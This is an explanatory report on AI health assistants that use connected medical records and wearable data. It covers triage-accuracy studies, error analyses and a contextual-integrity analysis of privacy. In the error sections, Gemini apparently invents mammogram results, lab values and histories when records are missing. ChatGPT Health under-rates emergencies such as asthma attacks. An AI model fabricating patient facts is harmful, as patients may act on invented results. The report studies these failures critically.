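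Adding test results and other findings helped mostly by reassuring people who weren't seriously ill. When patients could safely have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health sent 95.3% of them to a doctor on symptoms alone, but only 34.4% when it also had findings. For a young man with a sore throat, a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count reduced unnecessary referrals from 13 in 16 responses to none. The findings didn't help in emergencies, where ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 46.9% of responses without them and 56.2% with them, a difference that chance could explain. In one scenario, a banner offering crisis support appeared every time a man described suicidal thoughts, but never when the same description came with normal blood tests.

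These figures come from one version of the product in early 2026. The researchers also made ChatGPT Health choose one of four urgency levels, whereas in ordinary use it could have explained what would make the situation more urgent. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes part of the measured failure to the way such tests are set up. For connected records, a bigger limitation is that the researchers gave ChatGPT Health current clinical findings. A record would contain the strep test only if the young man had already seen someone about his throat, and last year's oxygen reading is little use during an asthma attack.

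*Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (2026) also found that both models generally diagnosed outpatients with low back pain more accurately when given structured clinical information than when given only the patient's main complaint. Even so, both missed too many of the serious conditions that back pain can signal.

Watches and fitness trackers raise a different problem because they produce so many readings. Several studies suggest that assistants do better when other software processes the numbers first. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues trained a separate model on sensor data from five million people to predict aspects of health such as cardiovascular risk. Four clinicians then gave 1,860 ratings to health summaries that Gemini wrote for 31 real people. They preferred the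 summaries that used the model's predictions, and found them safer and more personal than those based on the wearable data alone. Giving Gemini the predictions worked about as well as giving it the true measurements.

An earlier Google project, *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), gave both a specialised agent and a general-purpose model the same kinds of wearable data and lab reports. Clinicians rated 20% of the agent's summaries "Not Useful", compared with 30% of the general model's. Since both had the data, the improvement must have come from how the agent used it.

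Processing data before giving it to the assistant doesn't always improve the answers. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a system that turns a question into a calculation, runs it in tested code and passes only a short result to the assistant. Across nine models and 100 questions about synthetic data, this was 14 percentage points more accurate than giving the assistant the raw data. About half of that advantage disappeared when the researchers excluded a question that suited their system's own rules and the runs in which the raw data made a model exceed its output limit. On an existing set of questions about wearable data, the system was 50% accurate on those it could have answered, compared with 56% for raw data. A revised version matched raw data on a new set of questions but remained behind on the original answers.

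Some evidence suggests wearable data could eventually help with diagnosis. Breda and colleagues compared more than 500,000 days of readings with their assistant's diagnoses and found strong links with acute infections, especially influenza. They didn't test whether giving the assistant those readings would improve its diagnoses.

### Which questions gain most

In the Google study, the summary improved answers to short web searches the most. Clinicians' scores rose by 0.57 for searches, 0.38 for patient calls and 0.31 for chatbot templates, and the automated raters also found the largest gain for searches. A seven-word search contains almost no information about the person asking, whereas a patient who calls a nurse usually explains part of the problem. The ranking is tentative because the clinicians rated only 22 searches, and with the full record their scores rose less for searches than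 for calls.

The content of the question probably matters more than its length. The examples suggest large gains when a diagnosis or medicine changes the right advice, as with the pregnant woman's dizziness, and a short summary can usually provide that information. Questions about a doctor's plan, the reason for a test or a change over time are more likely to need notes and dated results. For example, an 88-year-old woman in the study asked about low blood pressure and lack of energy. Gemini could see in her full record that her doctor had already stopped her blood pressure medicine because her readings were too low, so it could look for other explanations.

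An everyday question may need only one fact from the record. OpenAI says that more than 70% of health-related conversations among early users took place outside its dedicated health space, and gives meal planning as an example. For a recipe, that fact might be a food allergy, but the short summary in the Google study had no heading for food allergies. Access to records probably helps least when someone with little medical history has a new symptom, and asking that person a few good questions is likely to help more.

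### Health outcomes and clinic visits

None of these studies measured whether people with connected records became healthier. OpenAI's July launch statement gives no figures on health outcomes or clinic visits either. It quotes a user, Blake, as saying that ChatGPT turned a scattered history into a clear timeline and wrote summaries to share with a physical therapist. OpenAI also reports that physicians tested the feature extensively before release and that its GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks. Such tests can show that answers are improving, but a good answer benefits patients only if they understand it and act on it, and many participants in the Oxford trial failed to do so.

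The effect on clinic visits could be helpful or harmful. If lab results in a connected record reassure people as they did in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people would make fewer unnecessary appointments. But false reassurance would keep some people who need care at home, and participants in the Oxford trial already tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, with or without a chatbot. The nearest real-world figures are for search engines. Breda and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which a rise in searches for a symptom predicted a fall in outpatient visits for the same problem, but this doesn't show how many of the people who stayed away should have seen a doctor.

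## Errors that remain or appear when records are connected

An assistant with access to medical records can make errors it couldn't otherwise make, such as basing advice on a prescription that ended years ago. Other errors, such as underestimating an emergency, occur with or without a record. Better handling of records could remove the errors that access causes, but the rest depend on the model's medical judgement and on what users tell it.

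In a Google study, Sayres and colleagues found that records made Gemini's answers more helpful. They also looked for mistakes in how Gemini used the records. Automated raters checked, for example, whether every fact about the patient came from the record and whether Gemini got the order of events right. These checks don't apply to answers written without a record, so the comparison covers only answers written with the short summary and those written with the full record.

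| Error flagged by automated raters | Short summary | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding when things happened | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Overlooking a contradiction | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Stating facts the record doesn't support | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Overlooking missing data | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Neglecting the most relevant facts | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Overlooking or playing down an abnormal reading | 1.1% | 0.4% |
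| Giving advice that is unsafe for this patient | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The table combines rates that the paper gives separately for web searches, chatbot templates and patient calls. Each type of error is uncommon. The full record made several types rarer, but it made time errors and overlooked contradictions more frequent. The ranking might differ if doctors had checked every answer, because the clinicians who rated the 95-question subset most often criticised how Gemini handled missing and conflicting data.

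### Old facts treated as current

In one example, a patient asked about a culture, a laboratory test for infection, taken in November. Gemini linked it to an abscess diagnosed in August and the antibiotic prescribed then, although that course would have ended months before the culture. Other answers listed discontinued medicines as current, relied on old test results when newer ones were available, or miscalculated how far along a pregnancy was.

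Sayres and colleagues report time errors in 69 answers based on the summary (2.79%) and 162 based on the full record (5.74%). These counts and percentages aren't quite consistent. The study describes 2,257 questions, which would make the error rates 3.1% and 7.2%. The separate rates for the three kinds of question reproduce both counts exactly, but only if there were about 2,220 answers with the summary and 2,820 with the full record. The 3.1% and 5.7% in the table are based on these totals.

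On either calculation, the full record roughly doubled the rate of time errors. The rate rose for all three kinds of question, from 4.8% to 6.3% for patient calls, from 1.6% to 4.8% for web searches and from 3.0% to 6.1% for chatbot templates.

The likely reason is that a summary lists the patient's current medicines, while years of notes also contain every prescription that a doctor later changed or stopped. Consumer products that fetch only part of a record might avoid some of this confusion, and Sayres and colleagues suggest that selecting the relevant parts could reduce errors. But selection could also cause errors if the software fetched the note about starting a drug and missed the one about stopping it.

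### Invented results where data was missing

Gemini sometimes made up blood pressure readings, lab values, symptoms or whole diagnostic histories. One patient asked about her mammogram results, which weren't in the short summary, and Gemini invented them. With the full record, it correctly told her that the results were missing.

Gemini invented histories mostly when it was asked about a specific result and had only the summary. This is a drawback of sharing less, even though clinicians found the answers based on the summary just as helpful overall. The same problem could affect people who connect their full records, which can also have gaps. If someone asks about a scan from a hospital they haven't connected, the assistant needs to recognise that it can't see the result.

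Some unsupported statements also came from real facts that Gemini misused. It sometimes attributed a relative's condition to the patient. In another answer, it found the correct dose of a medicine and how often the patient took it each day, but multiplied them wrongly, so its daily total was too high. A patient might easily miss such an error because the medicine, dose and schedule would all look familiar.

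### Mistakes already in the record

An assistant can also repeat a mistake that a clinician or clerk made years ago. Sayres and colleagues cite research that found relatively high rates of errors and gaps in medical records, including a 2020 study of mistakes that patients reported finding in their visit notes. In the Sayres study, Gemini accepted physically impossible changes in height and weight and overlooked notes in which the physical examination contradicted the symptoms.

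The error rates in the table don't measure how often the records themselves were wrong. The raters checked Gemini's facts against the record, so an answer that repeated a false diagnosis would count as accurate unless something else in the record contradicted it. Only the patient or a doctor who knew the case might recognise the mistake.

A personalised answer can make that harder. Suppose the practice that measured Ruth's LDL cholesterol still lists a statin she stopped taking last year. An assistant could correctly report that her LDL had risen from 141 to 162, conclude that the statin was no longer working well enough and suggest asking about a higher dose. Both cholesterol figures would be right and the reasoning would make sense, but the advice would depend on a medicine she no longer takes. She might not notice if the answer mentioned the statin only in passing. General advice would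 be less useful to her, but she would know it wasn't based on her own case.

People may not examine such answers closely. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that patients act on medical advice from language models regardless of its quality.

Sometimes the record is accurate but describes care that may be unsafe. One patient in the Google study asked about symptoms that suggested bronchitis. Her record showed a history of blood clots and a current prescription for a combined contraceptive pill, which can raise the risk of clots. Gemini mentioned both as reasons to see a doctor in person but, unlike ChatGPT in Fidji Simo's story, didn't warn that the prescription was a concern. The clinicians thought it should have.

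### Reasoning confined to known conditions

A patient's history can also narrow an answer too much. When one user asked how to treat skin redness, Gemini's answer covered only explanations related to conditions in the summary, namely hand dermatitis, lymphoedema (swelling caused by a build-up of fluid) and allergic reactions. A clinician called the answer potentially harmful because it left out other causes and didn't include clear advice to see a doctor for a diagnosis. The same problem appeared in a few answers based on the full record.

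Access to the record caused this error, because without the summary Gemini would have had no reason to favour those three conditions. The record was still relevant, since dermatitis often causes red skin, but a new symptom can have a cause that isn't in the record.

Gemini also made the opposite mistake of ignoring useful information. It recommended physical therapy to a woman who had said that it helped but she had stopped because of the cost, and it didn't mention the cost or the exercises she was now doing at home. Another answer listed the symptoms of syphilis without mentioning that the patient's record noted a possible exposure in an earlier year. Access to the records didn't help in these cases, since someone with no connected record could have received much the same advice.

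### Using a model to correct the answers

Sayres and colleagues tested whether software could find and fix these errors. An automated rater checked each answer, a second model revised those the rater flagged, and the rater checked the revisions. For answers based on the full record, this process reduced time errors from 162 to 4 and overlooked contradictions from 66 to 10.

Unsupported facts were harder to remove. They fell from 57 to 23, a reduction of 60%, although the paper's discussion gives the figure as 89%. The loop also introduced a few new faults, including three answers that no longer gave the reasons for their advice.

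Sayres and colleagues built the loop to test whether an automated process could identify and correct the errors, and they caution that it wasn't designed as a real safeguard. If the process worked, developers might be able to train the original model to avoid those errors. The 98% figure also depends on the accuracy of the automated rater, which both flagged the errors and assessed whether the revisions had fixed them. Any error it missed the first time would remain in the answer and wouldn't appear in either count. Having clinicians compare the original and revised answers would be a better test.

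### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health under-rated

An assistant can misjudge a case even when it has the relevant facts. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, lab results and other findings improved ChatGPT Health's advice overall, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to the emergency department immediately.

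The test had 60 scenarios, counting versions with and without clinical findings separately. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide how urgently each patient needed care. Half of the scenarios had one correct level of urgency, and the other half allowed two neighbouring levels. The researchers ran each scenario 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient repeated someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether an obstacle such as poor transport made it hard to get care. They collected all 960 responses between 9 and 11 January 2026, within days of the product's launch.

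The test used fictional patients and no connected records. The researchers typed each case into a new conversation. According to the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues, every prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in that message. The test therefore measured how it judged facts it already had, and supplying the same facts through a connected record would probably not have corrected that judgement.

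The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, covering only two conditions. One was a worsening asthma attack in a 36-year-old man or woman who had used a rescue inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health under-rated it in 28 of 32 responses. Some of these responses identified a raised carbon dioxide level as a warning sign but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

The other condition was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that can occur when the body lacks insulin. ChatGPT Health underestimated its urgency in 5 of 32 responses. In all five cases it had been given lab results, and some of the responses described normal readings, such as potassium, as reassuring. When it was given only the symptoms, it recommended the emergency department every time. This suggests that extra data can sometimes cause false reassurance, but five responses about one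 fictional patient are weak evidence.

ChatGPT Health did much better with emergencies that are easier to recognise. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection, none of its 128 responses underestimated the urgency. In less clear cases, 13.3% of recommendations changed when there were comments such as a friend saying the problem was nothing serious, compared with 3.3% without them. Most still fell within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

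The researchers also tried more suicide scenarios to see whether normal blood test results generally made the crisis banner disappear, as they had in one case. Across seven cases, each with and without test results, the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 versions. In one of the added cases, it appeared more often with test results than without them. These findings suggest that the banner was unreliable in general, and don't show that normal results consistently suppress it.

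### Criticism of the test, and later models

The published peer reviews of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper raise several doubts that later critics shared. One reviewer pointed out that two conditions were a narrow basis for a claim about emergencies. The same reviewer noted that varying the patient's details had hardly changed the answers, so the 960 responses were a less demanding test than they might seem. Another reviewer thought people in a real emergency would be more likely to call 911 than consult a chatbot. The researchers replied that some people would consult one anyway, and that even rare failures could cause serious harm at large scale.

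OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company said in Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that it was still improving the product before a wider release.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* examined that objection by running the same 60 scenarios, without the variations in patient details, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. For the four emergency scenarios, the share of under-rated responses depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question and recorded the answer:

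| How the models received and answered the case | Emergencies under-rated |
|---|---|
| Original wording, choosing one of four levels | 17% |
| Patient's own style of wording, answering freely | 50% |
| Patient's own style of wording, choosing one of four levels | 21% |

The free answers were often more cautious than the 50% suggests. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judge models generally scored this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Every under-rated free answer fell into that category rather than a less urgent one.

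The criticism weakens the 52% figure as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but the concern about asthma remains. Even with the original wording, the six models recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient with no test results in only 4 of 12 responses. The physicians in the original study had agreed that this case required an immediate emergency visit, but a physician who reviewed a sample of the answers disagreed. Follow-up questions might have helped the models decide. However, missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Health also underestimated the urgency of the version with oxygen, carbon dioxide and lung function readings in 13 of 16 responses.

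Neither study let the models ask the patient a question and use the reply. The critics consider this the most important missing experiment, and it would directly test OpenAI's objection. They propose writing the patient's replies in advance so that every model receives the same information.

Later models have made fewer such errors in at least one test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* looked separately at high-risk respiratory questions, with 50 responses from each model. ChatGPT-5.5 under-rated 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 52% because the questions and scoring differed.

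Evidence from ordinary use is less encouraging. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analysed 15,555 real health conversations with ChatGPT in four countries of the Global South. It scored the safety of each response twice, first on its own and then in light of what ChatGPT could have known about the user. Safety did not improve as OpenAI upgraded its models. Users ask about far more than emergencies, so a model could get better at recognising a severe asthma attack without making the average conversation safer.

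### A decade of Apple Watch data

Journalists have tested these products on their own data and found problems that fictional cases can miss. In January, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT Health a decade of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to grade his heart health. His column, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), describes the result.

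ChatGPT gave Fowler an F. It said it could produce a more useful score if he connected his medical records, and when he did, the grade rose to a D. His doctor disagreed with the F and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for another fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called ChatGPT's assessment "baseless".

ChatGPT gave the low grade largely because it treated uncertain watch data as reliable, a mistake it couldn't have made without access to that data. It relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. A proper measurement requires a treadmill and a mask, and independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates can be too low, by 13% on average. Fowler's recorded resting heart rate also changed sharply whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests that the devices measured it differently,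 but ChatGPT treated the changes as information about his heart.

Connecting Fowler's medical records gave ChatGPT access to his blood pressure and cholesterol but didn't correct its errors. When he repeated the question, the grade ChatGPT gave him varied between F and B. It sometimes failed to recall his age and sex or left recent blood tests out of its analysis. Claude, which he also tested, gave him grades between C and B-. His doctor ordered a blood test for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease, which neither assistant had suggested.

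OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the large swings, but acknowledged that ChatGPT might weigh data sources differently from one conversation to the next. The company was working to make answers more stable before opening the product beyond its waitlist. Fowler's request for a single letter grade also made an oversimplified answer more likely. He found ChatGPT more useful for charts and narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children.

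MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* contrasts Fowler's account with that of the US health official Amy Gleason's daughter, a young woman with a rare disease, and describes their experiences of ChatGPT Health's accuracy as polar opposites. In July, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*, by the journalist Amanda Caswell, reported a more basic mistake. These individual accounts don't show how common such errors are.

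*Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026), a small comparison, provides some more systematic evidence on wearable data. Raters checked sleep advice from three systems against the participants' data in 30 cases. The two physicians among them gave GPT Health 3.8 out of 5 for stating the data accurately, compared with 4.8 for a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task. Across all the raters, GPT Health still scored 4.9 for safety. An answer can therefore seem safe while misstating a date or a trend, and a reader without the original data would struggle to notice the error.

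## Judging the new information flows by contextual integrity

An accurate answer can still use medical information where it doesn't belong. Suppose Ruth asks ChatGPT to find a restaurant for a dinner with colleagues, and its reply, open on her laptop in the office, begins by mentioning her high cholesterol. The fact is correct and relevant to the food, but she had the blood test to find out about her heart. We can use contextual integrity, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to describe what changed between the clinic and the dinner and to judge whether the change is acceptable.

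Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. Cameras and loyalty cards record things that people do openly, so it is hard to object to them if privacy only means keeping secrets. Nissenbaum drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of separate "spheres of justice" to argue that each social setting has its own norms for gathering and sharing information.

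### The five parts of an information flow

Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010) develops the theory further. A context is a structured social setting, such as health care or a polling station, with its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. Nissenbaum describes any flow of personal information by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), type of information and transmission principle, which is the condition for passing the information on. Under confidentiality, for example, the recipient may not share the information with anyone else. Other principles include consent, notice, need, compulsion and sale.

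When a patient tells a doctor about heavy drinking, the patient is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. If the doctor then told the patient's employer, the subject and type of information would stay the same, but the sender, recipient and transmission principle would change. Most people would call that a breach of trust.

Nissenbaum judges a new practice by comparing it with the settled norms of its context. If it changes the people involved, the type of information or the transmission principle, it is a *prima facie* violation, which is suspect but may still be justified. She then considers possible harms, the effects on freedom, fairness and the balance of power, and how well the practice serves the purposes of the context. Her book gives the example of requiring doctors to tell public health officials about patients with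 certain diseases. This departs from strict confidentiality, but Nissenbaum accepts it because it supports the values of health care, not because other people's interests simply outweigh the patient's.

### Privacy as secrecy and privacy as control

Nissenbaum objects to the idea that information shared with anyone is "up for grabs". The section on *Privacy* in *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on digital social research, notes that many people wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would be unhappy if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. An older view, that people have privacy to the extent that others lack access to information about them, treats these cases alike because one more party learns the same facts in each. On that view, a patient would also lose some privacy at every appointment, and it would be hard to explain why the doctor must keep quiet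 afterwards.

Another view treats privacy as control over information about oneself. This explains the objection to the sale, at least if the patient hadn't agreed to it. But it also makes disease reporting look like a violation whenever a patient objects, and it makes almost any flow acceptable once a patient has clicked "agree". Nissenbaum instead describes the right to privacy as a right to live in a world where personal information mostly flows as people expect, and where those expectations support important social values.

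The theory also helps to explain why combining records matters. Prégent (2025) criticizes contextual integrity in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* but credits it with solving a puzzle about shopping carts. Ten people who each glance into someone's cart on different days learn much less than one party that records and stores the contents. Similarly, a dermatologist, a fertility clinic and a psychiatrist may each hold part of a patient's history with the patient's full approval, but a company that collects all three parts can see what they reveal together.

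### Four flows compared

The table starts with a flow that nearly everyone accepts. The last row shows the main change in each flow from the one to its left.

| | Patient tells doctor about symptoms | User asks assistant about a lab result | Assistant uses a diagnosis to choose a restaurant | Assistant passes a health fact to a third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender** | Patient | User, or the hospital at the user's request | Assistant's health data store | Assistant |
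| **Recipient** | Doctor | AI company | Same AI company, in a chat about dinner | Friend, colleague or business |
| **Subject** | Patient | User | User | User |
| **Type of information** | Symptoms and history | Lab result | Diagnosis | Whatever the message states or implies |
| **Transmission principle** | Confidentiality, for the patient's care | Company's terms, to explain the result | User's permission, for an everyday task | User's request, or the assistant's reading of it |
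| **Main change** | None | Recipient | Transmission principle | Recipient |

Asking an assistant about a lab result adds a new recipient. The transmission principle changes too, because the AI company doesn't take on a doctor's professional duties. These changes make the flow suspect under Nissenbaum's method, but there is a strong case for it. According to Prégent's summary, Nissenbaum includes relieving physical suffering, curing illness and promoting health among the purposes of US health care. More helpful answers, like those in the Google study, should serve these purposes, although there is still no evidence that they improve health.

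In the restaurant search, the AI company already holds the diagnosis, so no new party learns it. But the transmission principle changes, because the user shared the record to understand their health and the assistant is now using it for an errand. How much this matters depends on the diagnosis. A restaurant needs to know about a nut allergy, and people already tell waiters about theirs, but it doesn't need to know about depression or a past miscarriage. OpenAI's examples, a dietary restriction and a recent injury when planning a family weekend, are easy cases because a considerate friend would take both into account.

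When an assistant passes a health fact to a third person, the user may not have chosen the words. Telling a friend about one's own illness has long been accepted, and little changes if the assistant sends only what the user intended. In OpenAI's example of a training plan for a running partner, a few gentler runs would reveal little about Ruth's health, but a line explaining that she had started heart medication would reveal something she might have wanted to keep private. OpenAI says it has added safeguards to check that such sharing matches the user's request. Researchers can test whether agents respect such limits, as *Capable but Careless* (2026) does for agents that operate a computer.

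### How the boundary around ChatGPT's health data moved

When OpenAI announced the health feature in January 2026, it said that health information and memories would "never flow back into your non-Health chats". ChatGPT could still use information from those other chats, such as a recent house move, to improve a health answer. If someone asked a health question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest moving to the health space.

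This design kept medical information in a medical setting, a boundary that people already understood. Users didn't have to predict which diagnosis might come up in an unrelated conversation, such as one about a recipe. But the design protected people only if they asked their health questions in that setting, and by OpenAI's count more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place elsewhere. Those conversations had none of the added protections, and the answers couldn't draw on the user's records.

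In July, OpenAI removed this boundary for users who gave permission, which eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) called the biggest change in the release. OpenAI argued that moving to a separate space had added an unnecessary step. A stronger argument is that people don't always recognise when a question has a medical side. Someone planning a party could easily fail to mention a medicine that causes drowsiness, as the patient who wanted a glass of wine did in the Google study. In January's design, an ordinary chat couldn't have checked the record. At the July launch, users also had to approve the use of connected data unless they had chosen to always allow it.

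However, the 70% figure is weak evidence that people wanted the assistant to use their records in every conversation. It counts health conversations, so it doesn't measure how users felt about a diagnosis influencing a restaurant search or a weekend plan. Some early users may have stayed outside the health space to ask a question without involving their records. Early users had also chosen to try a new health product, so they were probably more comfortable with sharing than most people.

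The July change also made it harder to tell which norms apply. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, describes a similar problem with social media, which mix friendship, work and public debate until people are unsure how to behave. He also asks whether we should want technology to blur such boundaries. The same question applies to a chat window that handles both biopsy results and dinner bookings. Users can still get some of the old separation. According to OpenAI, chats from the earlier version remain in a project whose memories stay within it, and users can set up a similar project for new chats.

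In November, OpenAI extended the feature to dots, its always-on agents. Faisal reports that a dot can use connected health data to offer reminders and suggestions. ChatGPT's unprompted updates can also cover new records and trends in watch data. The software can now start information flows that usually began with a user's question.

Clinics already phone patients about abnormal results without waiting to be asked, which is a precedent for automatic updates. If Ruth's next blood test showed dangerously high potassium, an immediate alert could matter a great deal. But a nurse who phones can check the result first and ask whether it is a good time to talk, whereas an automatic update might reach someone in a meeting. The update might also be based on an outdated record, and someone who hadn't asked a question would have less reason to expect it or check it.

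Agents also make the relevant context harder to identify. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can turn one instruction into actions across several services, each with its own norms. By late November, OpenAI had replaced its July default of asking before each use. The case for health reminders is reasonable, but it doesn't justify giving an agent the whole record for every other task.

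### Old norms and newly settled ones

Nissenbaum accepts that comparing a new practice with existing norms is "inherently conservative", so she allows one to overcome the presumption against it if it proves morally superior. Van de Poel thinks this conservatism can still cause trouble when existing norms are unjust or when new problems need new norms. He is replying to the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill, who defends a version of Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it is there. Van de Poel has some sympathy with this caution, but points out that a norm may have survived only because it suits the powerful.

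US medical records are scattered among providers, which makes them a good test of that disagreement. The scattering gives patients some privacy, because a psychiatrist's notes may never reach a dermatologist, but it also means a doctor can miss a dangerous combination of drugs. We can't determine which effect matters more just by respecting the existing arrangement. The purposes of health care favour combining some of the information, especially lists of medicines, but don't require sharing every note.

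The opposite worry is that almost anything will pass the theory's test once people are used to it. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, imagines courts adopting the theory as a legal standard and predicts that companies would gain over time. A company that lost a case could bring back the practice in modified form. If it won, the practice could become part of the social background against which judges assess later practices. Prégent cites a related objection from the legal scholar Lisa Austin, that a society accustomed to public surveillance could no longer use the theory to explain what is wrong with that surveillance.

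Nissenbaum can reply that even a familiar practice should serve good purposes, but Prégent notes that evaluators consider those purposes only after a comparison with existing norms has flagged the practice as suspect. The choice of comparison therefore matters, because ChatGPT's November version seems to differ little from July's but a lot from January's or from a conversation with a doctor. If most users leave access switched on for several years, using a diagnosis in a restaurant search may seem as normal as telling a waiter about an allergy. Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss most of that change.

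### Norms for a new kind of recipient

When a technology creates a setting with no norms of its own, Nissenbaum looks for an older setting that resembles it. To judge how search companies track users, she compared searching the web with using a library, where librarians keep readers' records confidential. Prégent thinks this undermines the theory, since under the theory a library's norms get their authority from the history and purposes of libraries. Someone could instead compare the web with newspapers or television, whose norms favour openness, and reach the opposite conclusion. Even someone who accepts the library comparison has to choose between librarians' rule of confidentiality and the USA Patriot Act, which gave the government access to some records after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

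An AI assistant presents the same difficulty, because the norms that apply depend on what it resembles. If it resembles a doctor, strict confidentiality applies, but if it resembles a friend, taking a user's injury into account when planning their weekend is ordinary thoughtfulness. The norms of a search engine would allow much more commercial use. OpenAI developed its health feature with physicians but rules out diagnosis, so it places the product only partly within medicine.

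The parties to a dispute are also likely to prefer different comparisons. Diamantis expects Google to reject the comparison of its search users to library patrons and to describe them as consumers of its services. He adds that Nissenbaum doesn't rank the values a judge would have to balance, which include freedom, security, efficiency and the pursuit of wealth. People can even disagree about the purposes of health care. Following the sociologist James Rule, Prégent argues that someone could conclude that the dominant values of the US system are commercial, such as efficient diagnosis and getting drugs to market faster.

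According to Prégent, Nissenbaum conceded in 2019 that the relevant settled norms sometimes can't be found, but replied that other theories of privacy do no better then. Diamantis doesn't claim that they do, and allows that every alternative may be worse. Prégent accepts that contextual integrity can be used to assess a virtual agent that helps doctors within health care, but not technologies that profoundly change a setting's norms and values, at least until new norms have formed. Explaining a lab result is close enough to existing health care for the comparison to be useful. A general-purpose agent with access to someone's email, calendar and medical record is much closer to the cases that worry her.

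*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes a continuing disagreement over whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory for such agents. In the meantime, evaluators can compare an assistant to several human roles and check whether the comparisons lead to the same judgment. A doctor, a friend and a personal secretary would all be wrong to tell a colleague about someone's diagnosis without being asked, so evaluators need not decide which of them an assistant most resembles. The restaurant search is harder because a friend might reasonably use information that a doctor's receptionist should not.

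For now, the companies largely set the norms for these products, and OpenAI changed its own twice within a year. Users also influence the norms by accepting or refusing what the companies offer, but few can know what most other users have chosen.

### Whether the patient's choice settles the matter

Some critics fault contextual integrity for giving too little weight to individual choice. The objection has some force here, because people who connect their records have chosen to share them. Adults may tell whomever they like about their own illnesses, and it would be odd for a theory of privacy to forbid this for their own good. Nissenbaum's theory doesn't forbid it, because consent is one of the transmission principles, but other norms can still count against a flow the patient has agreed to.

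One reason is that people consent before many of the relevant facts are known. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer privacy policies can't fix the basic flaw in relying on consent, which is the assumption that people can understand everything relevant when they agree. She proposes substantive norms for each context that limit what information a website may collect and whom it may share it with. Someone who connected their records to ChatGPT in January could have read the whole announcement without learning that always-on agents would be able to use such data by November.

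A medical record can also contain information about people who haven't agreed to share it. ChatGPT invites users to add their family history, so Ruth's profile might show that her brother has schizophrenia. Ruth is the sender, but her brother is also a subject of the information, so her consent can't replace his. Doctors also collect family history, but they do so for the patient's care and under a duty of confidentiality.

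Ruth's choice justifies the flow most strongly when she asks about a particular lab result, because she knows what she is sharing and why. A general permission she gave months earlier is a much weaker justification for a message an agent sends on her behalf today.

### Which flows people accept

Surveys can show whether people's expectations depend on the factors Nissenbaum considers important. Gupta, Iyengar and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,539 US adults in July 2020 for *Consumer Views on Privacy Protections and Sharing of Personal Digital Health Information*. Each participant read nine scenarios in which an organisation reused personal data in connection with diabetes, and rated their willingness to share the data from 1 to 5. The scenarios varied in who received the data, where it came from, what it was used for and which privacy protections applied.

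| Change in the scenario | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|
| Asking people's permission | +0.32 |
| Letting people delete their data | +0.16 |
| Having experts check that privacy is well protected | +0.13 |
| Letting people see the data | +0.08 |
| Health records instead of places visited | +0.08 |
| Recommending changes to patients' care instead of publishing research | −0.09 |
| Technology company instead of university hospital | −0.17 |
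| Marketing a diabetes drug instead of publishing research | −0.40 |

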